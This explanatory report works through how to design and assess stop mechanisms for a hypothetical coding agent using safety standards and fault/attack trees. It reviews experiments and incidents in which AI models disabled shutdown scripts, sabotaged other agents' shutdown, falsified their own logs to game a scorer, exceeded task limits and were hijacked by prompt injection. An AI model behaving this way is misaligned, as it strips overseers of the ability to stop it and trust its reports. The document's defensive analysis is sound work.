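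Combinations of faults and attacks cause the most trouble. Suppose the company restricts the credential so that it can switch off only channel 2. An attack now works only while channel 1 is broken, which is 0.88% of the time. If attacks came at random in one demand out of a thousand, an attack would coincide with a broken channel 1 in about one demand in 114,000. According to Kolb and colleagues, the paper that added attacks to component fault trees similarly concludes that an attack is very unlikely to cause harm if it also needs several improbable, independent faults. But if the attacker is an employee who waits until channel 1 is out of service for testing, the estimate returns to one in a thousand.

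Other methods keep more of the information. With the attack-fault trees that Kolb and colleagues describe, analysts can calculate the time and cost of an attack as well as its likelihood, and examine the trade-offs between them. *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) adds defences as a third kind of leaf and keeps the three kinds separate, so an analyst can ask whether an attack alone is enough to cause the top event or whether a component must also fail. The attack alone is enough in the first version of the coding agent's tree, but not after the company restricts the credential. The analyst can work this out without probabilities, and the result does not depend on how patient the attacker is.

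Soltani and colleagues used such a tree for Gridshield, a system that protects the electricity grid by adjusting the power of car chargers. The analysis indicated that large attacks were unlikely without an insider's help. Nobody had assigned probabilities to the leaves, so "unlikely" is a judgement based on the shape of the tree.

A tree also covers only the top event its analysts chose. Analysts who built early combined trees assumed that the attacker wants the system to fail, so they extended a fault tree by asking how he could cause each fault. Kolb and colleagues point out that he may cause a fault only as a step towards another goal, for example by setting off a fire alarm to open a locked door. An outsider might trigger the coding agent's stop to interrupt the company's work. Covering that attack requires a second tree with an unwanted stop as its top event.

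### How industry joins the two disciplines

In *Security Informed Safety*, Netkachova and Bloomfield argue for joint work on safety and security: "If it's not secure, it's not safe". But in industry the two disciplines still mostly have separate standards. IEC 61508 covers functional safety, and the IEC 62443 series covers the security of industrial control systems. Engineers who follow IEC 62443 divide a plant into zones with similar security needs and control the connections between them.

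Both standards have four levels. A safety integrity level corresponds to a range of failure probabilities, while a security level in IEC 62443 describes the attacker that a system should withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations, and level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means and few resources. Attackers at level 3 have sophisticated means and know this kind of control system, and those at level 4 also have extensive resources and strong motivation. A stop mechanism could therefore reach level 3 for safety but only level 1 for security.

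IEC TR 63069, a technical report from 2019, connects safety engineering with security engineering. Its principles are that security measures should protect the safety functions, that safety functions should not weaken the security measures, and that the two should be compatible. Safety engineers may then assess a safety function on the assumption that the security measures around it work. Each discipline can keep its own methods, and the company could keep its figure of 0.00053, but the figure would depend on security measures that the calculation does not cover. Assuming that those measures work is a larger assumption for the coding agent than for a valve, because the agent already holds credentials and types commands inside the protected area.

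Pereira, Hirata and colleagues divide the work in more detail in *Towards combined safety and security constraints analysis*. The safety and security teams first meet to agree on the system's purpose, its boundaries and the unacceptable losses. The safety team then uses STPA, and the security team uses NIST SP 800-30, a US government guide to assessing security risks. The teams then meet again to compare results and agree on measures. In an example about a revolving door with a metal detector, the analyses produced twelve safety constraints and ten security constraints. Both teams wrote their constraints in the same four-part form (who acts, whether the action is required or forbidden, what the action is, and when), so a program could search the two lists for contradictions. It found that one list required the door to unlock in an emergency and the other required it to stay locked.

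This arrangement has an advantage over STPA-Sec, which Pereira and colleagues criticise for not describing how the two teams should share their findings. The security specialists can also keep a method they know. But a program can compare only the constraints that somebody has written down. The example of one revolving door also gives little idea of how the procedure would work with hundreds of constraints.

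Kolb and colleagues surveyed the field more widely. They started from nearly 5,000 publications and selected fourteen kinds of model that cover both safety and security. Most extend fault trees or attack trees, and many of the examples are small, such as a pipeline or a door lock. The survey's main finding is that the interaction between safety and security is "still ill-understood". None of the fourteen has a new way to represent these interactions or to measure the trade-off between a safer design and a more secure one.

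Soltani and colleagues have since made it possible to ask more precise questions about combinations of attacks, faults and defences, but the answers they demonstrate are mostly yes or no, or lists of combinations. The coding agent's company would still have no common unit for deciding whether to add a second channel. It can calculate that the channel lowers the chance of a failed stop from 0.0088 to 0.00053, and it can estimate in euros how much cheaper the channel makes it for an outsider to halt the company's work. Somebody still has to judge whether the safer stop is worth the greater exposure to outsiders.

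## What tests and incidents show about AI agents and being stopped

The company's values for *q* and *s* were invented. *q* is the share of demands in which the agent acts on the stop mechanism, and *s* is the chance that it then succeeds. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments that seem to measure these values, and the record of incidents has grown. Some of the experiments and incidents show an agent interfering with a stop mechanism. In others, an agent broke a different rule when nobody was trying to stop it, or carried on because no effective stop command reached it. Much of this material is nevertheless presented to the public as proof that AI systems resist being switched off.

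### Models that can disable their own shutdown

The best-known experiment comes from Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance*. Each model worked through simple maths problems and, partway through, received a notice that the computer it was running on would be shut down. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown program and finished the problems. OpenAI's o3, then the company's most capable model, did so in 79 of the first 100 runs.

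Palisade then added an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown and measured a shutdown resistance rate of 23.4% for another OpenAI model, o4-mini. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a small independent replication, found a rate of about 15% for the same model and condition, with a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 22%. BlueDot attributes the gap to its smaller sample, 100 runs against Palisade's 1,000. That may be right, but if the true rates were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so the set-ups may also have differed.

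Palisade also asked models to repeat their instructions and explain what they had done. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that many acknowledged the interference and said they had done it to finish the task. Others claimed that they had followed an instruction to override the shutdown, when they had been told the opposite. An explanation produced afterwards is weak evidence of what caused the behaviour. Because some of these explanations were false, the duty engineer should not accept an agent's own report as confirmation that a stop has worked.

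Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a more mundane explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* Palisade's models had two conflicting instructions, one to finish the problems and one to let the computer shut down. A model that gives the first more weight will remove whatever keeps it from finishing, even if it has no drive to survive. The researchers did not rule out self-preservation, but they concluded that the environment "has too many confounders to provide compelling evidence" of it. They found Palisade's follow-up work largely consistent with theirs and did not consider either set of results strong evidence of self-preservation.

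Palisade's larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several leading models of 2025, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. The rates varied widely between models. They also depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was, as expected under the ambiguity explanation.

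One result is harder to explain that way. The models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the *system prompt*, the text that sets up a model before the user's request arrives. Developers usually put standing rules there and expect them to carry more weight than the request. The coding agent's company would probably do the same with a rule such as "a stop order overrides every task", and it should test whether the rule works before relying on it.

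*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical paper, accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that one could read most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models as evidence against widespread resistance. This matters less to the company than to the philosophers, because a duty engineer has to stop one particular model, and an average over thirteen could be badly wrong for that model in either direction.

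### Agents that protect other agents

*Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff, September 2026) tests whether one AI agent will interfere when another is due to be shut down. According to Financial Express, the study tested 17 models and found interference in 38.3% of the runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% in control experiments. etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), which relies on a report by the German news site Golem.de, gives the same rates and describes the design in more detail. The press accounts give only an average across all the models, so the rates for individual models may differ greatly from it.

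The agents had no task that a shutdown would have interrupted. The researchers only asked them to examine their surroundings, in order to exclude the explanation that an agent interferes because it wants to finish something. They then varied the conditions, and the results are more useful to a designer than the headline rate. The right-hand column below applies them to the coding agent's company:

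| Condition in the experiment | Interference | A comparable situation at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown seems more final | More | The stop deletes the agent's work instead of suspending it |
| More agents take part | More | Ten agents share a project |
| An explicit ban on interfering | Less, but not zero | A rule in the agents' instructions |
| The agent due for shutdown is a stranger | Less | The agents have never worked together |
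| An unrelated task | Almost none | The other agents are busy with their own code |
| A task that itself triggers the shutdown | More again | One agent's job includes shutting down another |
| Shutdown appears as routine | Considerably less | The company stops agents every night |

Palisade's models interfered with shutdown because they had a task, while the row on unrelated tasks shows an almost-zero rate of interference. The experiments differ in what shutdown does to the task. In Palisade's, it ends the work halfway, but in the other, the work can continue while a different agent shuts down, so an agent busy with its own problem has no reason to look at the shutdown mechanism. A coding agent that receives a stop order in the middle of a job is in Palisade's situation, so the almost-zero rate is little reassurance to its owners.

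It remains unclear what drives the interference when there is no task. One possibility is what researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses call "peer preservation". Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes their earlier work, which reported that models engaged in deception, data theft and sabotage while preventing other models from being turned off. Another possibility is that an agent with nothing to do except explore will try out whatever it finds, and a shutdown mechanism is easy to find. This would not easily explain why the results differ between a familiar agent and a stranger.

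Whatever the cause, the result matters to any company that lets one AI agent supervise another. If the coding agent's owners replaced the duty engineer with a second agent, the decision to stop would depend on a type of system that has sometimes worked against stops in experiments. Financial Express adds that the experiments took place in controlled environments and do not show that an AI system could defeat a properly designed stop mechanism in real use.

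### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board of their own. About 700 of them joined the attack.

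Many of the agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded them, rather than by stealing answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

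None of METR's core findings is about an agent resisting a stop. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Nobody could have told the agents to call off the attack while its source was unknown, so the incident is poor evidence of how they would have responded. It is a case of agents working around a barrier, although they went through another company's systems to do it.

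The incident still matters for stop mechanisms because the agents also tampered with the records of their own actions, wrongly believing that the scorer would check them for cheating. METR found successful falsification, all of it small in scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The coding agent's monitor reads the same type of record, so an agent that falsified its log to please a grader would also prevent the monitor from raising an alarm, even if the agent had never considered the stop mechanism. Such a case would count towards *q*, which includes unintended interference.

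The agents also shared what they learned. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to produce information for the rest, and METR believes that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone. The earlier calculation for repeated attempts assumed that each attempt had the same independent chance of success. If agents can pass on what they find, the chance rises with each attempt, and hundreds of agents may soon be able to use what worked for one.

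The data behind METR's account is missing a small part of the activity, and there was so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The account is probably more reliable on the broad course of events than on the percentages.

The Stuttgarter Zeitung report *Nächster Alarm* (August 2026) describes a similar, smaller event. To solve a test task, an AI tried to infect publicly available software and manipulate people with phishing emails, which nobody had planned. By the newspaper's summary, this system too exceeded its limits to get a task done, which is different from resisting a stop.

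### Stops that fail with nobody opposing them

Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) recounts how Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, watched her AI agent, OpenClaw, delete her emails. She typed "Do not do that" and then "STOP OPENCLAW", but neither had any effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process by hand, hundreds of emails were gone. The agent also ignored a confirmation step she had set up.

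A typed message is only more text for the model to process, and the agent could continue its task without doing anything to prevent a stop, so continuing was not necessarily defiance. Ending the process worked at once because it did not need the agent's cooperation. In machinery terms, Yue first asked the machine to halt with its power on and then cut the power.

Software that looks more like a real control can have the same weakness. Companies often build agents with frameworks, ready-made software that includes functions to pause a run, cancel it or end it after a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) points out that the names of these functions imply that no controlled action will happen while a run is paused or cancelled, and sets out to measure how far the frameworks fall short of that. The coding agent's company can test this by cancelling a run just as the agent is about to change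 a file, then checking whether the file changed.

Perez, a law professor, examined how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He took 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near-harm involving AI, and had two language models from rival companies classify each one independently. He settled their disagreements by rules fixed in advance. After he removed the cases in which AI was incidental, 1,213 remained. In 972 of them, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system before the harm was complete.

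In 340 of the 972 cases, a stop was available but nobody used it. The other 632, about 52% of all the incidents, had no usable stop. Perez attributes 506 of those to missing legal or institutional authority and 126 to missing technology. Financial Express overstated the finding by counting all 972 cases when it reported that 80% of incidents had "no usable stop".

The legal figure comes mostly from systems unlike a coding agent. It depends heavily on one rule of classification, under which harm from fabricated images and similar content on platforms counts as a legal gap. Perez's percentages also make it possible to work out the counts for systems with different degrees of autonomy:

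| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | No stop available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only produces output | 883 | 155 | 190 | 538 |
| Assists a person's decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 59 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 35 |

Perez defines an agentic system as one that pursues an objective over several steps with little supervision. No stop was available in 35 of the agentic incidents. The technology was missing in 30 of these and legal authority in 5. In the largest group of agentic incidents, 47 in total, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. Perez also describes a similar case that did not involve AI. At a station near Boston in February 2026, riders walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button.

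Some caution is needed with these counts. The two language models agreed in only about 60% of cases on whether a stop had been feasible, and they were less consistent about a system's autonomy than about what had stopped it. Many of the agentic systems were vehicles and robots, and a crash that lasts a second counts as unstopped even if a stop was available in principle. The database also collects things that went wrong, so it will rarely include a stop that quietly prevented harm.

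Perez classified only two incidents as resistance to a stop. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting the same political topic into unrelated answers and, in Perez's words, "resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it". Neither is a clear case of opposition, because a car may move off when its software misreads the situation, and a chatbot may keep producing bad answers when the first repair does not work.

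### How much the studies read into the behaviour

Those two cases show how easily the word "resist" can imply a motive when there was only a malfunction. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not want. They compare it with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could master human language. They argue that the ape research attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and they warn that research on scheming risks the same faults.

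The complaint about anecdotes applies well to the story of Yue's emails and to a striking sentence picked from a model's explanation of itself, but less to a study with 100,000 trials. The 2026 experiment with several agents also partly addresses the complaint, since it included control runs and was designed to rule out one rival explanation. Summerfield is an author of both papers, so he evidently thinks the subject can be studied.

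The complaint about theory is harder to answer. The terms "self-preservation" and "peer preservation" describe a behaviour without explaining it, and a good explanation would have to predict when the behaviour disappears. The explanation that the instructions were ambiguous does this for Palisade's results, since it predicts that clearer instructions should reduce interference. No current explanation predicts the results in every condition of the multi-agent experiment.

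The failure rate of a stop can be measured without knowing the agent's intent. If a model disables its shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs, the stop has failed 79 times, whether the cause was a survival drive or a badly written instruction. Intent matters when someone uses that rate to predict what will happen in another situation. An agent confused by conflicting instructions should improve when the company rewrites them. An agent that was trying to stay on might only become more careful about when it interferes, and a low failure rate in tests would then be weaker evidence that the stop will work elsewhere.

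### Estimating *q* and *s* for a deployed agent

Palisade's percentages correspond to the product *qs*, not to *q* alone. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* explains that the experiment counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further questions after the shutdown should have taken effect. The count would therefore leave out failed attempts, so *q* could be higher than the reported percentages.

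These results also come from a set-up in which the model could reach its stop mechanism. If the coding agent could reach its own as easily and behaved like o4-mini in BlueDot's replication, *qs* would be 0.15, and the chance of a failed stop would be 0.00053 + 0.99947 × 0.15, or about 0.15. That is too high even for level 1, and this value of *qs* is about thirty times the illustrative 0.005. If the company moved the mechanism so far out of reach that only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the chance of a failed stop with the same agent would fall to about 0.002, which is level 2. The one in a hundred is again invented. None of these experiments measures *s* for a mechanism outside the agent's reach.

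The incidents do not give a reliable estimate of *q* either. Only two of the 1,213 involved resistance, but in most of them nobody tried to stop the system. A better comparison is with the 38 agentic systems that did stop, which include one case of resistance, the robotaxi. That gives a rate of 2.6%, close to the 0.02 assumed for the coding agent. The agreement means very little, because with a sample this small the true rate could be anything from below 0.1% to about 14%, and most of the agentic incidents involve machines that have little in common with a program that writes code.

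So the company has no published value of *q* to adopt, but the experiments suggest what would raise or lower its own. It is likely to be higher if a stop cuts off unfinished work, if the instructions leave open which order takes priority, or if the agent works alongside others it knows. It may be lower if stops are routine. A value of 0.02 is possible for a well-instructed agent, but it is not a cautious estimate.

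The most common failure in Perez's agentic cases is that nobody uses the stop, which neither *q* nor *s* covers. A stop was available in about 85 of those incidents, and people or systems used it in 38. These counts don't give a failure rate for duty engineers, because the database leaves out most of the stops that worked. But they also don't support the earlier calculation's assumption that the coding agent's engineer misses only one alarm in a hundred.

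## Deciding whether the agent belongs in the threat model

A threat model lists whoever might act against the system, and the coding agent's company has to decide whether to list its own agent. If it leaves the agent off, its engineers will design the stop mechanism to withstand crashes, mistakes and intruders, but nobody will check whether the agent could lift its own network block. If it includes the agent, the engineers will have to keep the alarm rules, logs and test schedule out of the agent's reach, which costs money and slows some ordinary work.

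Specialists disagree about whether to treat the agent only as a hazard or as a threat source. Some AI safety researchers would rather build an agent with no reason to interfere with the stop mechanism, so that its owners never have to defend against it.

### The agent as a hazard only

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, several experts objected to the idea that a machine had rebelled. The Indian broadcaster Zee News collected some of their comments. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil compared OpenAI's excuse to an airline blaming hundreds of cancelled flights on a computer smarter than its staff. "I refuse to believe that AI did this. OpenAI did this," she said. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who used to direct machine learning ethics work at X, said that calls for a big off switch let the industry avoid the structural problem of agents receiving tools and credentials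 they do not need. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* quotes Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable, who described the label "rogue" as "a dangerous way of deflecting blame".

A good engineering argument supports these complaints. Somebody opened every route from the coding agent to its stop mechanism, by issuing a credential, connecting two networks or rewarding the model for finishing tasks whatever was in the way. If the company describes the agent as an adversary, investigators may blame the agent for an accident and look no further, as they often did with "operator error", and the people who made those decisions will make them again. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* that researchers thought the attack noisy, old-school and stoppable. If they are right, ordinary security work would have been enough to stop it, without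 a theory about the agents' goals.

But a threat model does not assign blame. A bank that lists its cashiers as a threat source is still responsible if it gives one of them the only key to the vault. Chowdhury's own account also supports listing the agent. She says systems trained to complete goals may treat an instruction to stop as an obstacle and try to get past it, and she calls this "a design and training problem". She is probably right about the cause, but an engineer who accepts her account still has to design a stop that holds when the agent tries to get past it. Many companies also rent their models, so they cannot correct the training themselves.

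The argument is much stronger as advice about what to do first. Before the company pays for a barrier against misuse of a credential, it should ask whether the agent needs the credential and who approved it.

### The agent as a threat source

Government security agencies have moved towards the opposite answer. In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They warn that agents built on language models may behave differently during an evaluation and may bypass system-level instructions to reach their objectives. They also say that some AI systems have shown they can deceive strategically, which can include misrepresenting their actions to avoid being shut down. In one of their examples, an agent tasked with maximizing uptime disables security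 updates because they require a reboot. A reboot is a short stop, so this agent has interfered with a stop mechanism while pursuing only its task.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) then issued its own interim advice, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 20 August. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC warns agents could find and exploit weaknesses in the technical controls around them. The agency tells organisations to model threats before deployment and not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model.

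The PFD calculation helps explain the advice about built-in safeguards. Suppose the model behind the coding agent has learned to refuse any command that would damage the stop mechanism. The same model produces both the command and the refusal. If it misinterprets its situation badly enough to issue the command, the same error will probably also prevent the refusal. This is a common-cause failure with a β that could be close to 1, whereas a network block on separate hardware does not depend on the model's judgement.

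Recent incidents also make it risky to leave the agent out of the threat model. In one test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of 122 runs.

The case for including the agent in the threat model has limits. Evidence that an agent can find a weakness does not show that it will look for one, and the agencies are careful about this distinction. They mostly describe unexpected behaviour, literal readings of instructions and shortcuts, and they use "insider threat" for an agent that somebody else has compromised. Stricter controls can also provoke interference, as they do with machine guards. An entry that lists only "the agent" is too vague to design against, so the company has to state its assumptions.

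### Removing the reason to interfere

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write about AI alignment, thinks that a design which depends on defeating the AI is already wrong. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* argues that everything that happens inside a computer follows from something the AI's designers started, so if a program is searching for a way to hurt them, they chose to run that search. At best, they are wasting computing power on a search they hope will fail. No part of the design should therefore "pit the AI's wits against our wits".

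Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it does not resist when authorised people correct it or switch it off. They have tried for more than a decade to work out what would make a capable agent behave this way.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017) has one of the more hopeful results, for a model in which a robot wants what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off. If the person always decides correctly, proposing is never worse than the other two options, because the person's decision carries information the robot lacks.

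A small example with invented numbers shows why. The coding agent estimates that a database change has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the company and a 20% chance of costing it 30. If the agent makes the change at once, the average value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits for an engineer who always stops bad changes and never stops good ones, the average is 0.8 × 10 = 8.

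Real engineers make mistakes. If the engineer is wrong in a share *e* of cases, whichever kind of change it is, waiting is worth 8 − 14*e*, which is better than 2 only while *e* is below 6/14, or 43%. The agent tolerates much less error when it is more confident:

| The agent's confidence that the change is good | Highest error rate at which waiting is still better |
|---|---|
| 80% | 43% |
| 99% | 2.9% |
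| 99.9% | 0.3% |

An agent that is 99.9% sure would therefore bypass an engineer who is wrong one time in a hundred, believing that it was acting for the company's benefit. *The Off-Switch Game* assumes that people err mainly when little is at stake, but the trade-off is the same. It gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and argues that the car should not offer the child an off switch. This is sensible for a toddler, but less reassuring for a duty engineer facing an agent that is confident and wrong.

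Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, explains why the difficulty is so general. He asks for an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. For an agent that maximises expected value, the conflict takes one line of algebra. Let *U* be the value it places on carrying on and *P* the value it places on being shut down. If it leaves the button alone, somebody presses it with probability *g*. If it interferes, that probability falls to *f*. Interfering gains it:

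(*g* − *f*)(*U* − *P*)

An agent that prefers to carry on gains by preventing the button from being pressed, while one that prefers to be shut down gains by getting it pressed. Thornley's First Theorem proves this link between preference and action for a wider class of agents than expected-value maximisers. His Second Theorem suggests that any agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference between carrying on and being shut down.

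The Third Theorem concerns patience. Suppose that interfering lowers the chance of a stop from 0.5 to 0.3, and that the agent values finishing today's task at 100 and being stopped halfway at 40. Interfering gains it 0.2 × 60 = 12, so it would give up as much as 12 to interfere. If the agent also cares about the next month of work, and so values carrying on at 1,000 instead of 100, it would give up as much as 0.2 × 960 = 192. Companies want agents that can handle longer projects, and those agents have more to gain from interfering.

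The theorems apply to an agent unless it violates at least one of their conditions. Thornley looked for a condition that developers could feasibly train a useful agent to violate, and whose violation would help keep the agent under control. On a first look he found none that clearly met both tests, and he thinks closer study is necessary. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which defends the pessimistic view, argues that corrigibility is an especially difficult goal to train into an AI and that the difficulty will grow.

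In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer proposes giving the AI the primary goal of being shut down, with useful work as a secondary goal. The AI would run inside two nested sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. The inner sandbox would be deliberately weak, so that any AI with worrying abilities could escape it, and the off switch would be just outside. An AI that escaped would press the switch at once, and one that couldn't would do its work.

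Conitzer raises many of the objections himself. The AI might cause great damage to ensure its shutdown, or its owners might respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and starting again. He also notes that a prompt is only one influence on a language model's behavior, so a model trained to complete every objective might postpone its shutdown until it had finished the others. Thornley's First Theorem points to a further problem for the coding agent. If the agent wanted to be stopped, it could delete customers' records until the duty engineer shut it down.

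Yudkowsky's principle can still serve as a rule about what to build. A company that follows it will avoid training the agent against its monitor and will give the agent legitimate ways to finish its work. But nobody can yet confirm that an agent has no reason to interfere, so the principle doesn't justify leaving the agent out of the threat model. A block on a separate machine is also consistent with the principle, since it gives the agent nothing to outwit unless the agent is already looking for a way past it.

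### When an outsider supplies the motive

Another argument for listing the agent holds even if machines have no intentions. A language model receives both its instructions and its working material as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish them. An outsider can therefore hide instructions in something the agent will read, an attack called *prompt injection*. If the attack works, the agent carries out the outsider's instructions with the company's credentials.

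The joint guidance gives several hypothetical cases. In one, a company lets an agent approve purchases and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy", because someone without authority gets a trusted party to act for them. The logs look normal, since every action came from an account allowed to perform it. In another case, a dishonest employee asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall's logs. The agent does both, destroying records that investigators would need.

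The coding agent reads bug reports from customers, documentation for outside software and, if the company allows it, web pages. Strangers can write to all of these. The company's threat model includes malicious strangers, and a stranger who hijacks the agent can do whatever the agent can do. So the stop mechanism has to hold against the agent's abilities, even if the agent would never misuse them on its own.

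Making the agent corrigible does not remove this problem. An agent that always defers to authorised people is still vulnerable to someone who convinces it that he is authorised.

Hijacking also affects *q*, which the earlier formula treats as the share of demands accompanied by interference. A hijacker creates the demand by giving instructions that make a stop necessary, and he may interfere with the stop as part of the same plan. If, for illustration, one demand in fifty came from a hijacker who always interfered, *q* would be 0.02 even if the agent never interfered on its own account. Many hijackers would only want to steal something quickly and would ignore the stop mechanism, so the true share could be much lower.

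The argument fails for an agent that reads nothing an outsider can write. Only a few useful agents are like that, but it is worth checking whether an agent is one of them before spending money.

### What two rules require

IEC 61508, the standard behind the PFD calculation, and the European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023) both mention deliberate harm. Neither was written with language-model agents in mind, but the wording of each implies a partial answer to whether the agent belongs in the threat model.

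The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires a hazard analysis to cover all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults, foreseeable misuse and "malevolent or unauthorised action". If the analysts find that such an action is reasonably foreseeable and amounts to a security threat, the standard recommends a security threats analysis but does not require one.

The words "or unauthorised" matter more here than "malevolent". A coding agent that bypasses a network block to finish its tests has no malice in any ordinary sense, but its action is unauthorised. The committee was surely thinking of people, but after the experiments and incidents of 2025 and 2026, a company that gives an agent credentials and a command line would find it hard to argue that unauthorised action was unforeseeable. On this reading, the standard recommends a security analysis that includes the agent, and the analysts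 do not have to decide what the agent intends.

The Machinery Regulation is narrower. It requires control systems to withstand external influences where the circumstances and risks make this appropriate, including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. This covers an outsider who hijacks a machine's AI, but it does not naturally cover an AI that misbehaves by itself, because an AI that the manufacturer built into the machine is neither external nor a third party.

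The regulation separately requires that control systems with self-evolving behaviour, meaning those that keep learning, must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. It therefore treats the learning system as a hazard that needs limits, and the outsider as the malicious party. Because the regulation applies to machinery, the company running the coding agent on rented servers could borrow this reasoning but would not have to follow the regulation. A company that puts a similar agent in charge of a robot arm might have to.

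### Means, opportunity and motive

Investigators who suspect an employee of sabotage traditionally ask whether he had the means, the opportunity and a motive. The company can decide whether an agent belongs in the threat model by asking the same questions, slightly adapted, before anything happens.

*Means* is the agent's ability to defeat the stop mechanism if it tried. This includes skill as well as tools. The company can measure it by telling a copy of the agent in an isolated environment to try to defeat the mechanism. The joint guidance recommends regular assessments of an agent's ability to bypass safeguards, including monitors and human approval.

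*Opportunity* is a path from the agent's actions to some part of the mechanism. That part may be a credential, a server, a log file or the duty engineer, who reads messages that the agent writes. The analyst can look for these paths in the control structure from the hazard analysis. The six agencies recommend STPA and STPA-Sec for agents.

*Motive* needs the most adjustment when applied to an agent. It means anything that would lead the agent to act on the mechanism, such as an unfinished task, a habit from training or an instruction from an outsider. The analyst therefore does not have to decide whether the agent really wants anything.

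The company should list the agent as a threat source to the stop mechanism if it has the means and the opportunity, unless somebody can show that no motive could arise. It can leave the agent out if the system is built so that the agent lacks the means or the opportunity. Lack of a motive is the weakest reason for leaving the agent out, because a single new document or task can give the agent one without anyone seeing it happen.

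Three systems show how the answers differ. The first two are as hypothetical as the coding agent:

| | Greenhouse controller | Customer support agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it does** | Reads thermometers and opens vents | Answers messages, looks up orders and makes refunds up to $50 | Writes code and runs commands for hours |
| **Means** | None | Slight, with two simple tools | Considerable |
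| **Opportunity** | None, since the stop is a switch on the power supply | None at present, since the stop runs on a separate system | Several paths, through credentials, logs and network |
| **Motive** | Irrelevant | Any customer can try to supply one | Unfinished tasks, and text written by outsiders |
| **Threat source to the stop mechanism?** | No | No, until its access changes | Yes |

The greenhouse controller resembles MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that Thornley uses as an example. MuZero doesn't represent the possibility that people could shut it down, and it couldn't prevent them, so its wants, if it has any, make no difference. The controller can still be an adaptive hazard. If its makers retrain it every season and penalise it for each emergency shut-off, training may favour running the vents in a way that keeps the air around the emergency thermometer cool while the far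 end of the greenhouse overheats. This possibility belongs in the hazard analysis, and a second emergency thermometer would guard against it better than a password.

Customers could hijack the support agent, so the company should list them as threat sources to its money and data. They cannot currently use the agent to reach the stop mechanism, but that could change. In an example from the joint guidance, an organisation adds a third-party scheduling tool to its support agent without reviewing what the tool can access. An attacker takes over the tool, the agent keeps relying on permissions that nobody has checked since the agent started, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The table should therefore record the facts behind the support agent's "no", so that whoever adds a tool knows to reassess it.

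For the coding agent, the entry in the threat model might read as follows:

- **Reach:** the code repository, the cloud account, its own server, and any log or server that its credentials open.
- **Knowledge:** everything in the company's source code, which may include the monitor's alarm rules, and everything in calendars it can read.
- **Abilities:** those of a skilled programmer who works without pause, can make many attempts and may be following an outsider's instructions.
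- **Outside the model:** physical access to the servers, and control of the hosting company's own systems.

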